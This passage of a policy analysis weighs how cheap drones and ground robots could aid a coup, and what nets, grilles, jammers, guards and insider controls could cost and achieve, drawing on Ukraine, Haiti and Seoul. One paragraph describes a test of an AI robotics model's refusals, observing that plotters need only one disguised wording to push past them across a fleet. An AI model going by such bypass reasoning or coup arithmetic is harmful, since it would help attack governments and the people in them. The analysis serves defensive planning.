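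Both studies concern vehicles seen from above, but the most convincing success outside the laboratory was against drones that follow people. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella. A tracking drone judges distance by how large the person appears in its picture. The pattern makes the software mark a smaller area as the person, so the drone calculates that the person is moving away and flies closer. This worked every time on a drone whose software the team knew. It also worked on three commercial models whose software was unknown to them, and the demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed.

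Drawing a drone closer is useful if it carries only a camera and someone is ready to catch it with a net, but it would be disastrous with an FPV drone carrying explosives. The study covers only drones that track people from within about 20 m, so it doesn't show that an umbrella could hide anyone from a drone searching a city.

After drones attacked its airfields in June 2025, Russia tried a cruder defence, painting some of its aircraft differently and putting tyres on them, according to an analyst interviewed by Euromaidan Press. Ukraine says the drones could use AI to find their targets when they lost their signal (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*). The analyst thought the changes might confuse such software, but nobody seems to have published evidence that they did.

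Guards would not know which software the plotters used, and a pattern that fools one model often fails against another. Curtains, shutters and windowless rooms work regardless of the software because they block the camera's view, and they also work against human pilots.

### Adding the layers together

Suppose that jamming stops 50 per cent of the drones that attack a ministry, nets stop 60 per cent of those that remain, and guns stop 50 per cent of the rest. These numbers are assumed, because nobody has published real ones for a defended building. If each layer works independently of the others, the share that gets through is

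(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

If none of the drones needs a link, jamming stops none of them and 20 per cent get through instead of 10 per cent. Plotters who need 10,000 drones to arrive would then have to send 50,000 rather than 100,000, which is still five times as many as they need because of the other defences.

The 10 per cent figure assumes that the layers fail independently, but a surprise attack can catch the jammer switched off and the shooters indoors at the same time. Suppose guards have warning of half of all attacks, and jamming and guns each stop 90 per cent of drones with warning and 10 per cent without it. Each of these two layers still stops 50 per cent on average. With nets unchanged, 0.4 per cent of drones get through when the guards have warning and 32 per cent when they don't. The average rises from 10 per cent to 16, and plotters would try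 to attack when the guards are unprepared.

Layers of defence can also interfere with each other. Nets, for example, may block a jammer's signal or a shooter's view. The safest combinations use defences that fail for different reasons. Fog hides drones from gunners but doesn't weaken a net. A jammer and a radio detector are a poor pair because a drone with no radio link defeats both.

### When too many arrive at once

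The percentage of drones stopped also depends on how many arrive, because the guards can engage only a limited number. Suppose six shooters each have time to fire at one drone, with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. If six drones arrive together, the shooters stop three on average, or 50 per cent. If 20 arrive together, they still stop three on average, which is only 15 per cent, and the other 17 get through.

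Davis traces this reasoning to Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who studied missile attacks on ships. Missiles arrive in a salvo, and once the salvo exceeds what the defenders can shoot down, the excess gets through. In the simplest form,

drones that get through = drones that arrive − (shooters × drones each can stop).

Hiring more shooters is expensive. If each shooter fires at one drone, the guards would need about 56 shooters to let only three of the 20 drones through, because two or three have to fire at the same drone to be fairly sure of stopping it. They would also need a way to agree on who fires at which drone. If six shooters facing six drones pick their targets at random, they will sometimes pick the same one, and three or four drones will get through instead of three.

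When drones saturate the defences, losing jamming does more harm than the layer calculation suggests, because the jammer also reduces the number of drones the shooters face. In the next table, which keeps the same assumed numbers, the six shooters stop three drones in every case, and a net then stops 60 per cent of the rest.

| Drones sent | Jamming | Left after jamming | Left after shooters | Left after net | Share that gets through |
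|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Stops half | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 12 | Fails | 12 | 9 | 3.6 | 30% |
| 40 | Stops half | 20 | 17 | 6.8 | 17% |
| 40 | Fails | 40 | 37 | 14.8 | 37% |

As the attack grows, the shooters stop a smaller share of the drones. Without jamming, the share that gets through approaches 40 per cent, which is what a net alone would let through. At that rate, plotters would have to send 25,000 drones for 10,000 to arrive.

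Staggered arrivals and automation on the defenders' side could ease the pressure on the shooters. Drones rarely arrive at exactly the same moment, especially if they cannot communicate with one another. If the 20 drones arrive over 20 seconds and each attempt takes a shooter five seconds, the six shooters can make 24 attempts and stop about 11 drones. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* reports that dozens of companies in Ukraine are developing homing for interceptor drones, which could let guards fly many more interceptors at once.

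### A fault in every machine

A large fleet is cheapest to build from identical machines, but they all share the same faults. Suppose each of 10,000 drones has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 drones fail, give or take a few dozen, and the plotters can plan for that. If a single software fault is responsible, the average is still 1,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole fleet fails and a 90 per cent chance that none of it does.

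Ordinary technology has failed in this way without being attacked. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. In December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and the company suspended its service. A secret robot army might be even more fragile, because its owners could not test 10,000 machines together in a city without being discovered.

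Guards could look for such a fault deliberately. Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy the same model of drone and take its software apart, which the guards could do if the plotters used commercial machines. If the plotters had built their own, the guards would have to learn from wrecks during the fighting, which is probably too slow for a coup that lasts a day. The guards might still notice by accident that every robot stops at the same kind of obstacle, and tell the other guard posts.

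A manufacturer can stop its machines by cutting off a service they need, as SpaceX did with the Russians' Starlink terminals, or by sending an update that disables them. A robot company might do this to machines that a president or a hacker had turned against the constitution, but not if its chief executive were leading the coup.

Robots that use the same AI model share another weakness, because its maker trains it to refuse dangerous requests and a refusal would stop all of them. DeepMind tested such refusals with hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal ones. According to 凤凰网, its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, up from 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. But that still leaves one in 200, and plotters with time to experiment would need only one wording that worked, which they could then give to all their machines.

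Plotters can reduce these risks by using several designs. If two halves of a fleet run unrelated software and each has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal fault, the chance of losing everything falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But they then need a second set of engineers, tests and suppliers, any of which might expose the plot.

The plotters can also disconnect the machines before the attack, so that nobody can jam them or send them an update. But then the plotters cannot correct a fault either, so a trick that stops one robot will still stop the others later in the day. To send a fix, they would have to reconnect the fleet, which would make the guards' jammers useful again.

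## What would it cost to protect a capital, and could it be ready in time?

Nets, shotguns and interceptor drones are fairly cheap, but keeping trained people on duty with them every night for years, in case of a coup attempt, costs far more. A government also has to pay in advance, because a coup may be over within hours and most of these defences take weeks or months to install.

### What the equipment costs

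A radio-controlled FPV drone cost as little as $350 in May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent, while Just Security gives a minimum of $400. The Sting, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor drone, cost about $2,300. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026), a defence ministry adviser says the average interceptor costs up to $3,000.

Prices for ground robots vary by a factor of four. razomua.media's *When an FPV drone costs more than logistics* gives $30,000 to $40,000 without citing a source. The head of the manufacturer Tencore said its TerMIT robot costs about $12,000 on average, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*. Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine Will Procure 25,000 UGVs* (2026) reports 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias. That is about $10,000 per robot if the contracts cover all 25,000,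 or $20,000 if they cover only half. Most of the robots on order carry supplies, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026), so these averages are a poor guide to the price of an armed robot. The machine-gun robot that guarded the village crossroads cost $26,000 to $29,000.

The best price estimate for window grilles comes from British prisons. The UK government's *£35 million government funding boost to stop drones smuggling contraband into prisons* announces up to 13,000 grilles, which works out at about £2,700 a window. Prisoners will make many of them, which keeps the cost down. The announcement also mentions £10 million already spent on measures such as netting and wires, but gives no price per square metre. At the expensive end, UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026) reports that donors gave $3.3 million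 for 22 air-defence gun turrets, or $150,000 each.

Road netting is the hardest item to price. In February 2026 Ukraine allocated 1.6 billion hryvnias, about $37 million, towards its target of 4,000 km (Muravskyi, 2026, *Ukraine plans to equip 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*). That works out to about $9,000 per kilometre of the target.

That is probably too low. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls the money "additional", so other budgets presumably pay for part of the work, perhaps including the military engineers' wages. If the money had paid for only the 1,670 km or so that crews had built in 2026 by mid-November, each kilometre would have cost about $22,000. Euromaidan Press reports that the Kherson region budgeted about $18,000 per kilometre for materials alone, and that one of its officials gave a cost of roughly $40,000.

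*Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 kilometers of front-line roads* (Myronyshena, 2026) puts the need much higher, at $300 million, or $500,000 per kilometre. But that sum also covers road repairs (UNN, *Drone protection and evacuation corridors*, 2026).

| Item | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, radio-controlled | From $350 | May 2026 | Kyiv Independent |
| Interceptor drone | $2,300 to $3,000 | April–May 2026 | Kyiv Independent; Ukrainska Pravda |
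| Ground robot, mostly for supplies | $10,000 to $12,000 | 2026; undated | Militarnyi; Defence Blog |
| Ground robot, highest report | $30,000 to $40,000 | 2026 | razomua.media |
| Road net, per km | $9,000 to $40,000 | 2026 | Muravskyi; Euromaidan Press |
| Window grille | £2,700 (about $3,600) | June 2026 | UK government |
| Prison netting | No unit price | June 2026 | UK government |
| Gun turret | $150,000 | February 2026 | UNITED24 |
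| Shotgun | $1,000 | – | Assumed |
| Anti-drone cartridge | $5 | – | Assumed |
| Portable jammer | $20,000 | – | Assumed |
| Pocket radio detector | $100 | – | Assumed |

The conversion from pounds assumes $1.35 to the pound. The last four prices are round guesses, and real prices vary widely. For example, a jammer that covers two frequency bands costs much less than one that covers twenty.

### Why the cost exchange misleads

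Ukraine now spends less to stop a large drone than Russia spends on the drone. A Shahed-type drone costs at least $35,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. If 60 per cent of interceptors succeed, as Ukraine's government says, the defenders use an average of 1.7 Sting interceptors for each Shahed they stop. That costs them about $3,800, at most about a ninth of what the Russians paid.

The same interceptor is poor value against FPV drones, the kind a coup would probably involve. Even if it succeeded as often, which is a generous assumption, stopping a $350 FPV would cost $3,800, or 11 times the drone's price. A shotgun is much cheaper to use, since even 20 cartridges fired at one drone cost only $100.

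But neither ratio should decide what a government buys. The cost exchange matters most in a long war, in which the side that pays more for each loss may run out of money or production capacity. A coup lasts a day or two, so a government could afford to spend more on each interceptor than the attacker spends on each drone. No government would refuse to fire a $2,300 interceptor at a $350 drone that was about to kill the prime minister.

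The ratio also leaves out the cost of paying guards until an attack comes. The defenders do not know when that will be, so someone with a shotgun must always be on duty. Suppose staffing one guard post day and night costs $500,000 a year and an attack comes after 20 years. The government will have spent $10 million on that post before the guard fires a $5 cartridge. Plotters avoid this expense because they can buy their drones a few months ahead and need their people only for the attack.

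Plotters also choose where to attack. Spending money to protect nine ministries well leaves plotters fewer weak targets, but it does little for a badly protected television station, because guards at the ministries cannot shoot at a drone on the other side of the city.

### A worked example with ten buildings

Suppose a government wants to protect ten sites, such as parliament, the head of government's office, the main ministries and the state broadcaster. All the quantities in the next table are assumptions, as are the prices marked A. Prices marked R come from the reports above.

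| Equipment | Quantity per site | Unit price | Cost for ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window grilles | 200 | $3,600 (R) | $7.2 million |
| Bollards, gates and stronger doors | One set | $500,000 (A) | $5 million |
| Radar, cameras and microphones | One set | $500,000 (A) | $5 million |
| Interceptor drones | 40 | $2,300 (R) | $0.9 million |
| Jammers | 4 | $20,000 (A) | $0.8 million |
| Nets over entrances and courtyards | 0.5 km | $40,000 per km (R) | $0.2 million |
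| Shotguns | 12 | $1,000 (A) | $0.1 million |
| **Total** | | | **$19.2 million** |

The cost estimate for the nets is probably too low, because it is based on prices for country roads. In a city, builders have to place posts between buried pipes and leave room for fire engines. But even at ten times the price, nets would add only $1.8 million to the total.

Staff cost much more. Assume that each site needs 12 people on duty:

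- four lookouts, one for each side of the building
- four shooters
- two interceptor pilots
- one operator for the detectors and jammers
- one person in charge

A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,750 of them (also an assumption) after holidays, illness and training. Keeping one post filled at all hours therefore takes five people, and twelve posts at each of ten sites take 600.

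If each of them costs $100,000 a year including pension and overheads, staff costs come to $60 million a year. Training at an assumed $5,000 a head and upkeep at an assumed 15 per cent of the equipment's price bring the annual running cost to about $66 million. The five-year total is about $349 million, including the original equipment, which accounts for less than 6 per cent.

Ten thousand FPV drones at $350 each would cost $3.5 million, a hundredth of that. This understates the plotters' costs, because they would also have to pay for storage, software and launch sites, and probably for better drones. But most of the gap comes from the government's need to guard ten buildings around the clock. If the plotters attack one building, only 12 of the government's 600 people (2 per cent) will be on duty there. The other shifts at that building will mostly be asleep, and the guards at the other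 nine cannot safely leave.

A government could cut this bill by using the armed guards that many capitals already post at these buildings. If they filled the lookout and shooter posts, the government would have to hire only 200 people, at $20 million a year, although guards cannot watch the sky while they are checking passes. Gun turrets might also replace some shooters, since a turret is a single purchase of $150,000 and a staffed post costs $500,000 every year. But turrets still need an operator, and Ukraine bought the Sky Sentinels to shoot at Shaheds, not FPVs.

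The cheapest version uses only grilles, nets, bollards and doors. These cost $12.4 million in the example, or about $22 million over five years with upkeep, which is 6 per cent of the full scheme. They would not stop a camera drone from watching the square or a robot from occupying it, but they would be in place at any hour of the day or night.

Rich countries could afford either version. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, prioritised $250 million in 2026 for counter-drone grants to the 11 states involved in hosting the football World Cup and to the Washington area. That averages about $21 million each, slightly more than the equipment in the example would cost. Finding enough staff may be harder. Germany plans to double its federal police anti-drone unit to 300, according to CNA's *Germany boosts police anti-drone unit after airport incident* (2026). If all 300 worked in the field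 on the same roster of five people per post, 60 would be on duty nationwide at any time, half the number needed for the ten buildings in the example.

### Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. Lorries had carried the hidden drones to within a few kilometres of the bases. Ukraine called the operation Spiderweb and said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Even on the American estimate, Ukraine hit about one aircraft for every six drones it sent.

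These bases had guards, fences and air defences, but the defenders expected missiles and long-range drones launched from Ukraine, which radar operators would have had time to see. A drone launched from 6 km away and flying at 100 km/h arrives in under four minutes. The bombers were parked in the open, and that is too little time to tow a bomber into a hangar, even where one is available.

Ministers are easier to protect than bombers because, if warned, they can walk to an inner room in less than four minutes. Spiderweb's drones also only had to destroy things, while a coup might require drones to hold a runway or guard a prisoner.

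Larger attacks are also harder for plotters to prepare. President Zelenskyy said that Spiderweb, which used 117 drones and had the resources of a state behind it, took more than 18 months to prepare. A fleet of 10,000 drones would be 85 times as large and much harder to hide. But a plot to kill a few leaders in one building might need fewer drones than Spiderweb did.

A government that recognises an attack only when it starts can still close shutters and park lorries across gateways, as Turkish councils did. Grilles take much longer to fit. British ministers announced theirs in June 2026 and expect to finish by spring 2027, and some earlier prison projects took years.

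### Were guarded sites ready in 2025 and 2026?

The most detailed public review is the US Defense Department inspector general's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Investigators visited ten military sites where drones had intruded and interviewed officials from 35 organisations. They concluded that "a large percentage of installations" had no approval to use counter-drone systems. The exact percentage is not public.

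Much of the trouble was paperwork. The department had issued more than 20 documents on the subject, some of which contradicted each other. Officials had to buy equipment and test it on site before they could apply for permission to use it. A base also had to be on a list of protected places, but the policy office and the armed services kept conflicting lists. Military Times (2026) reports that Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where 75 per cent of the world's F-35 fighter pilots train, was not designated for protection. At one Navy site the security staff were contractors, who had no authority to operate counter-drone equipment even if the site qualified.

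Bases kept their right to defend themselves against a hostile act, so a soldier could lawfully shoot at an attacking drone. But many sites lacked approved equipment for doing so, and presumably practice in using it. A policy signed on 8 December 2025 has since widened the area that base commanders may defend and let senior service leaders designate protected sites (DefenseScoop, 2026). But in August 2026 the general in charge of the US counter-drone task force said it had "a ton of work to do", according to *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026). *The White House drone plot is a warning law enforcement can't ignore* (Goldenberg, 2026) similarly points to gaps in police training and detection.

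In early August 2026, Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany suspended operations after a drone with a detonator was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane. Investigators ultimately found three drones there, whole or in pieces. The German government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. According to The Insider's *Germany plans “Cyberdome” and mobile anti-drone units after Leipzig airport sabotage attempt* (2026), the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, now plans mobile police teams in nine cities. They will defuse bombs and protect Berlin's government district, as well as airports, railway stations and other transport hubs.

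In June, before the Leipzig attack, Dobrindt called for permanent drone protection of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, according to Euronews' *Could drones target Germany's parliament?* (2026). His call suggests that the building did not yet have it. In Britain, the barrister Ryan (2026) points out in *Beyond 2019* that the government's only published counter-drone strategy dates from October 2019 and is more than three years past the end of its planning period. Secret plans for Westminster may well be newer.

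None of these reviews tested a capital's defences against a coup, and military bases are larger and harder to watch than a ministry. But bases have fences, armed guards and security budgets, and many still could not lawfully switch on a jammer in 2025, so most ministries are probably no better prepared.

### Insiders and orders to stand down

Money spent on guards helps the plotters if the guards join them. In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, whom it was supposed to protect, and its commander took power. If Niger had bought jammers and interceptors for the palace, that commander would have controlled them.

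A few disloyal people could do a lot of damage. If 1 per cent of the 600 guards in the example would help plotters, and they are scattered at random, a shift of 12 has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one. Across all ten sites, where 120 people are on duty, the chance is 70 per cent. A government should therefore expect a traitor to be on duty somewhere and limit what one person can switch off.

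How much one person can switch off depends on how the defences are controlled. If a single control room runs the jammers and detectors for all ten sites, one operator, or anyone with a stolen password, may be able to disable them all. If each site has its own controls and shutting them down takes two people, plotters need 20 people, two at each site, to do the same. Separate systems cost more and make it harder for sites to share warnings. Requiring two people also delays a shutdown when a jammer is blocking ambulance calls by mistake. Grilles and bollards have less to switch off, but someone can still lower a bollard or open a door.

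An order to stand down is harder to defend against because it can come from someone with the authority to give it. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Police closed off the National Assembly and special forces landed by helicopter. Staff barricaded the doors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to lift martial law, and the troops withdrew.

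The staff in Seoul had no special equipment or warning, and the people who would normally protect the building were taking orders from the other side. The staff's barricades only had to hold until the vote, and the soldiers held back from using their weapons, whereas robots might use theirs. But the furniture in the barricades was available immediately and didn't depend on any system that an official could switch off.

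## Would these defences force plotters to recruit more people?

Defences force plotters to recruit more people only by creating work that the plotters' machines can't do, such as moving a barricade or searching a prisoner. Destroying robots is not enough by itself, because plotters can buy spares. In 2026 there is still plenty of work that machines can't do, as armies and police have found in Ukraine and Haiti, but better software could let machines do much of it.

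### Replacing lost machines

Suppose plotters need 200 ground robots still working after four rounds of fighting, and lose a quarter of their machines in each round. About 32 per cent (0.75^4) survive all four rounds, so the plotters must start with about 632. At $35,000 each, the middle of the highest price range reported for Ukrainian robots, that costs about $22 million. Without losses, they would need only the 200 robots, which cost $7 million.

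Even 632 robots may be an overestimate, because that figure assumes they are all in danger from the first round. If the plotters keep 200 in action and the rest somewhere safe, they lose 50 in each round, replace them from the reserve, and need only 400 in total. The gap between the two totals grows quickly as losses get heavier.

| Lost in each round | Robots needed if all go in at once | Robots needed with a safe reserve |
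|---|---|---|
| 10% | 305 ($11 million) | 280 ($10 million) |
| 25% | 632 ($22 million) | 400 ($14 million) |
| 50% | 3,200 ($112 million) | 600 ($21 million) |
| 75% | 51,200 ($1.8 billion) | 800 ($28 million) |

The last column is too favourable to the plotters, because guards who face 200 robots at a time would probably stop a larger share of them than guards who face 632. The true number therefore lies between the two columns.

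In both columns, the losses increase the number of machines the plotters need but not the number of people. A remote operator survives when his robot blows up, and he can take over a spare. Bidochko makes a similar point about Ukrainian rescue missions, in which a destroyed robot means lost equipment and operator time but no additional casualty. A coup that lost a quarter of its soldiers in each round would probably run out of soldiers willing to continue well before the fourth round.

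### What people would still have to do

Lorries, desks and locked doors that delay a robot may also force plotters to send someone to clear the way. Jorge Rivero writes for the Modern War Institute that when his bomb-disposal team in Afghanistan lost contact with its robot, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. Special machines can clear some obstacles. The Zmiy, a Ukrainian robot that costs about $20,000, clears 7,000 m² of mined ground a day. But guards can pile up furniture in any shape, and nobody seems to sell a robot that can clear such barricades.

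Anyone who follows a robot into a ministry to open doors or free it from a stairwell takes a much greater risk than an operator in a distant room. Guards can shoot or arrest him with the weapons they already carry. If they do, the plotters cannot buy a replacement, as they could for a robot.

Plotters would also need people to guard prisoners. A robot parked outside a locked room might keep a minister in, but somebody would still have to search him first and move him if loyal troops approached. If plotters held 20 leaders, with two guards for each on each of two shifts, they would need 80 guards.

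Plotters could avoid repairs more easily. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people in their drone and robot battalions, according to the Modern War Institute, and a mobile repair van developed in Lithuania carries two technicians. Plotters who expected to finish within two days could abandon broken machines and use spares. The robot that held a Ukrainian crossroads for six weeks needed maintenance every 48 hours, so a longer attempt would need mechanics, parts and a safe place to work. A barricade that prolongs the attempt can therefore make plotters need mechanics, even if they work far from the building it protects.

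### How many people stand behind each machine

Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator. If the same is true of ground robots, running 200 of them around the clock would require 400 operators working 12-hour shifts. That is more than the number of soldiers some past coups needed, and nearly as many as the 500 who overthrew Nkrumah.

There seems to be no published count of everyone who supports a Ukrainian ground robot, including mechanics, drivers and planners. According to Bidochko's figures, by mid-2026 Ukraine's ground robots were starting a mission about every three and a half minutes, or roughly 410 a day. These were spread across 230 units, so each unit averaged fewer than two a day. A workshop of ten people seems large for so few missions, but the same workshop also repairs drones, and a single robot mission can last 12 hours.

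Robots have still saved Ukraine a lot of labour in the most dangerous places. One regiment uses them for up to 90 per cent of its deliveries. The Third Assault Brigade increased its monthly robot deliveries from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later, and says that robots now do all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield.

A figure of 30 per cent often appears in arguments about how many soldiers robots can replace. According to Bidochko, it comes from a 2024 model in which Ukraine's General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. The Modern War Institute article presents this reduction as one the army has already achieved. Bidochko's description is more specific, so it is safer to treat the figure as an estimate.

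Either way, the figure measures casualties, not how many soldiers a unit needs. If a unit would have lost 100 soldiers in a month, robots might reduce that to 70. The army would then need 30 fewer replacements, but just as many soldiers to hold the trench. Fewer casualties could also help plotters recruit, because people are more willing to do a job that is less likely to kill them.

### The argument for infantry

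Ukrainian commandos landed on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea coast, in August 2024. They fought, destroyed equipment and left. When Ukraine raided the spit again in July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot armed with a machine gun, which attacked the targets. Bidochko says this was probably the first combat mission of its kind. The robot did work that commandos had done in the earlier raid, at least in an operation where nobody meant to stay.

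Holding a town with robots is harder, and Ukraine still relies on soldiers to do it. The Atlantic Council reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says robots already let the army take some people off the front line but cannot yet replace humans at scale. Rivero similarly concludes that robots can take over some of the deadliest jobs and free infantry for work that needs judgement.

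This argument is weaker for a coup than for a war. Ukraine defends a front more than 1,000 km long against an enemy who keeps coming back, while plotters might need to hold ten buildings for two days. If nobody tries to retake a television station, a robot outside the door may be enough to hold it. The plotters need infantry when someone inside refuses to leave, or when loyal police try to get back in. Guards therefore increase the number of people plotters need more by continuing to contest a building than by destroying a few robots in the street and then going home.

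### Who retook the ground in Haiti

Haiti is the best test so far of what drones can do in a city without many soldiers, although there the government had the drones. In early 2025 a coalition of gangs called Viv Ansanm was advancing through the capital, Port-au-Prince, and hoped to overthrow the government. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up a task force that included private contractors, and in March 2025 it began attacking the gangs with small drones carrying explosives. One contractor was Vectus Global, run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater. It sent nearly 200 people, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

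This small force killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, almost nine per operation, according to a Human Rights Watch count cited in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). At least 60 of the dead, including 17 children, were reportedly not gang members. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Isenberg, 2026) cites a CNN report of more than 2,000 drone strikes by October 2026.

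The drones helped stop the gangs' advance but regained very little ground. In Inter-American Dialogue's *What’s Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti’s Conflict?*, Robert Muggah of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, estimates that gangs still held 80 to 90 per cent of the capital after about a year of strikes, roughly as much as when the campaign intensified. Diego Da Rin of the International Crisis Group explains that there were too few ground forces to secure the areas the drones had hit. A new international Gang Suppression Force was supposed to help, but in March 2026 it had only about 1,000 of its planned 5,500 personnel, according to Lieber Institute's *Haiti’s Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026).

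Where the Haitian government regained ground in the first half of 2026, police went in on foot. In the Bel-Air district they moved from door to door, supported by drone strikes. The United Nations (2026) reported in July that specialised police units had pushed gangs out of some strategic places and secured universities and government buildings in the centre, but it called these gains "partial and fragile". The police did not have enough people to stay everywhere. UN experts found that when gangs moved to the outskirts, security forces had to follow, which made it harder to hold recaptured areas, according to EWN's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown* (2026).

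The government's forces advanced faster in the autumn, after more people arrived. El Salvador sent some 2,500 troops. On 12 November these troops joined Haitian police and an armed group controlled by the government in an operation to recover the national stadium, according to ABC Color's *Cinco fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026). In early December, police, coast guards, Salvadoran soldiers and Vectus seized a power plant and the coast guard's headquarters in Carrefour, on the edge of the capital. ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) reports that no police officer had worked at Carrefour's police station in more than three years.

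Elsewhere, the Gang Suppression Force, Haitian soldiers and vigilantes were helping to reopen roads and drive out gangs, ABC News reported in *Haitians dare to dream of new life* (2026). The police alone number about 10,000, according to a Haitian Times article that Carroll (2026) reposted in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti*.

The extra troops may not explain all the gains. Drone strikes continued throughout, helicopters took part, and 20 months of attacks had presumably weakened the gangs. Some of the gains were only days old in early December. Still, drones had killed people for more than a year without recovering much of the city, and the most obvious change in the autumn was the larger number of people on the ground.

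Drones seem to have let Haiti's police achieve more with the people they had. In the first three months of 2026, security operations caused more than 69 per cent of the 2,387 deaths and injuries that the UN recorded in the country, or about 1,650. The police had one officer killed and nine injured in those operations. A force with so few casualties needs few replacements. We can learn little from Haiti about armed ground robots, which can stay in a street far longer than a small drone can stay in the air.

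### Could plotters manage without more people?

Plotters could try to make up for heavy losses by stockpiling machines beforehand. If each robot were 1.5 m long and 1 m wide, 632 of them, packed tightly, would fit into about 950 m², a modest warehouse. That number of robots is 4 per cent of the 15,000 ground robots that Ukrainian makers delivered in 2025. A rich company could probably hide such an order among its ordinary business. Hiding 51,200 robots would be harder, since they would fill 11 football pitches and exceed three years of Ukrainian deliveries at the 2025 rate.

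Larger stockpiles also need more people who know about them. Suppose that storing, charging and moving every 50 robots takes one person who understands what they are for, and that each such person has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing the plot. A stockpile of 632 robots needs 13 people and has about a 3 per cent chance of exposure. A stockpile of 3,200 needs 64 people and has a 12 per cent chance. Heavy losses can therefore force plotters to recruit more people before the attack, even if they need no more during the fighting. The risk of exposure would not restrain a president who already commanded a robot army, because he would have no stockpile to hide, or a company whose factories ran without workers. Forethought warns that AI could develop weapons without the human staff who might otherwise blow the whistle.

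Killing leaders instead of capturing buildings is the most worrying alternative, because the plotters would not have to take prisoners and might not need anyone inside the building. Nets and guards could still save the leaders, but the plotters would respond to failed attacks by sending more drones rather than more people. Leaders who expect an attack are hard to find. Haiti's gang leaders moved constantly, fortified buildings and dug underground shelters. By March 2026, drones there had killed more than a thousand people but no major gang leader, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, quoted in Small Wars Journal. The prime minister did announce in November that one leader, Mathias Saintil, had died during operations that used explosive drones (Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026)). Ministers who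 did not expect an attack would be much easier to find.

Killing a leader also does not make anyone obey the killer. Gunmen assassinated Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, at his home in July 2021, but they did not govern the country afterwards. Other politicians claimed his authority, and gangs took over much of the capital. Plotters gain less from an assassination if the state has a clear line of succession and the successors are not all in one place. They would have to find and kill more people, or recruit the survivors' guards and officials.

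Plotters could use fear to gain some of the support they need. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a trick from Singh's book in which plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody dares to object, each officer concludes that the others support it. Armed drones outside would make objecting even more frightening, and the plotters would not have had to recruit any of the officers beforehand.

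Fear has worked less well against people determined to stay. Haiti's gangs became more cautious and attacked less in daylight, but they kept most of the capital for more than a year. Kherson's officials have also kept working despite the drones. Guards in a coup might give up sooner, because they could save themselves by going home, while gang members who surrendered faced prison or worse. But a locked door remains an obstacle even when guards are afraid, and it gives the guards behind it more time to find out whether the plotters are really winning.

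Full autonomy would remove the operators. Bidochko expects large fleets to need software that lets one person supervise several machines. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists the next steps as automatic switching between communication channels, navigation without satellite positioning, and automation of routine jobs such as planning routes. If one person could supervise ten robots, the number of operators for a force of 200 would fall from 400 to 40. As of late 2026, truly autonomous machines are still a tiny share of those used in combat, but that share could grow quickly.

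Autonomous machines would probably replace the operators before they replaced the people inside the building. Software that can drive a robot across a square is already in use, but no robot seems to exist that can dismantle a barricade under fire and then handcuff a minister. If someone built one, the plotters could replace lost machines without adding people at any stage of the attack. Forethought's argument is about such machines, which could do everything a soldier does.

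Plotters might still need people after seizing power. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. He adds that AI could replace the officials and workers who refuse to cooperate with a new regime, which nets and bollards would not prevent.

### When plotters capture the defences

The lawful government may have drones of its own, and plotters could use the same cheap defences against them. If plotters captured a ministry, they would also capture its nets, grilles and jammers, which would then hinder loyal forces trying to retake the building with drones. Those forces could send in soldiers instead, but the building's barricades would slow them too.

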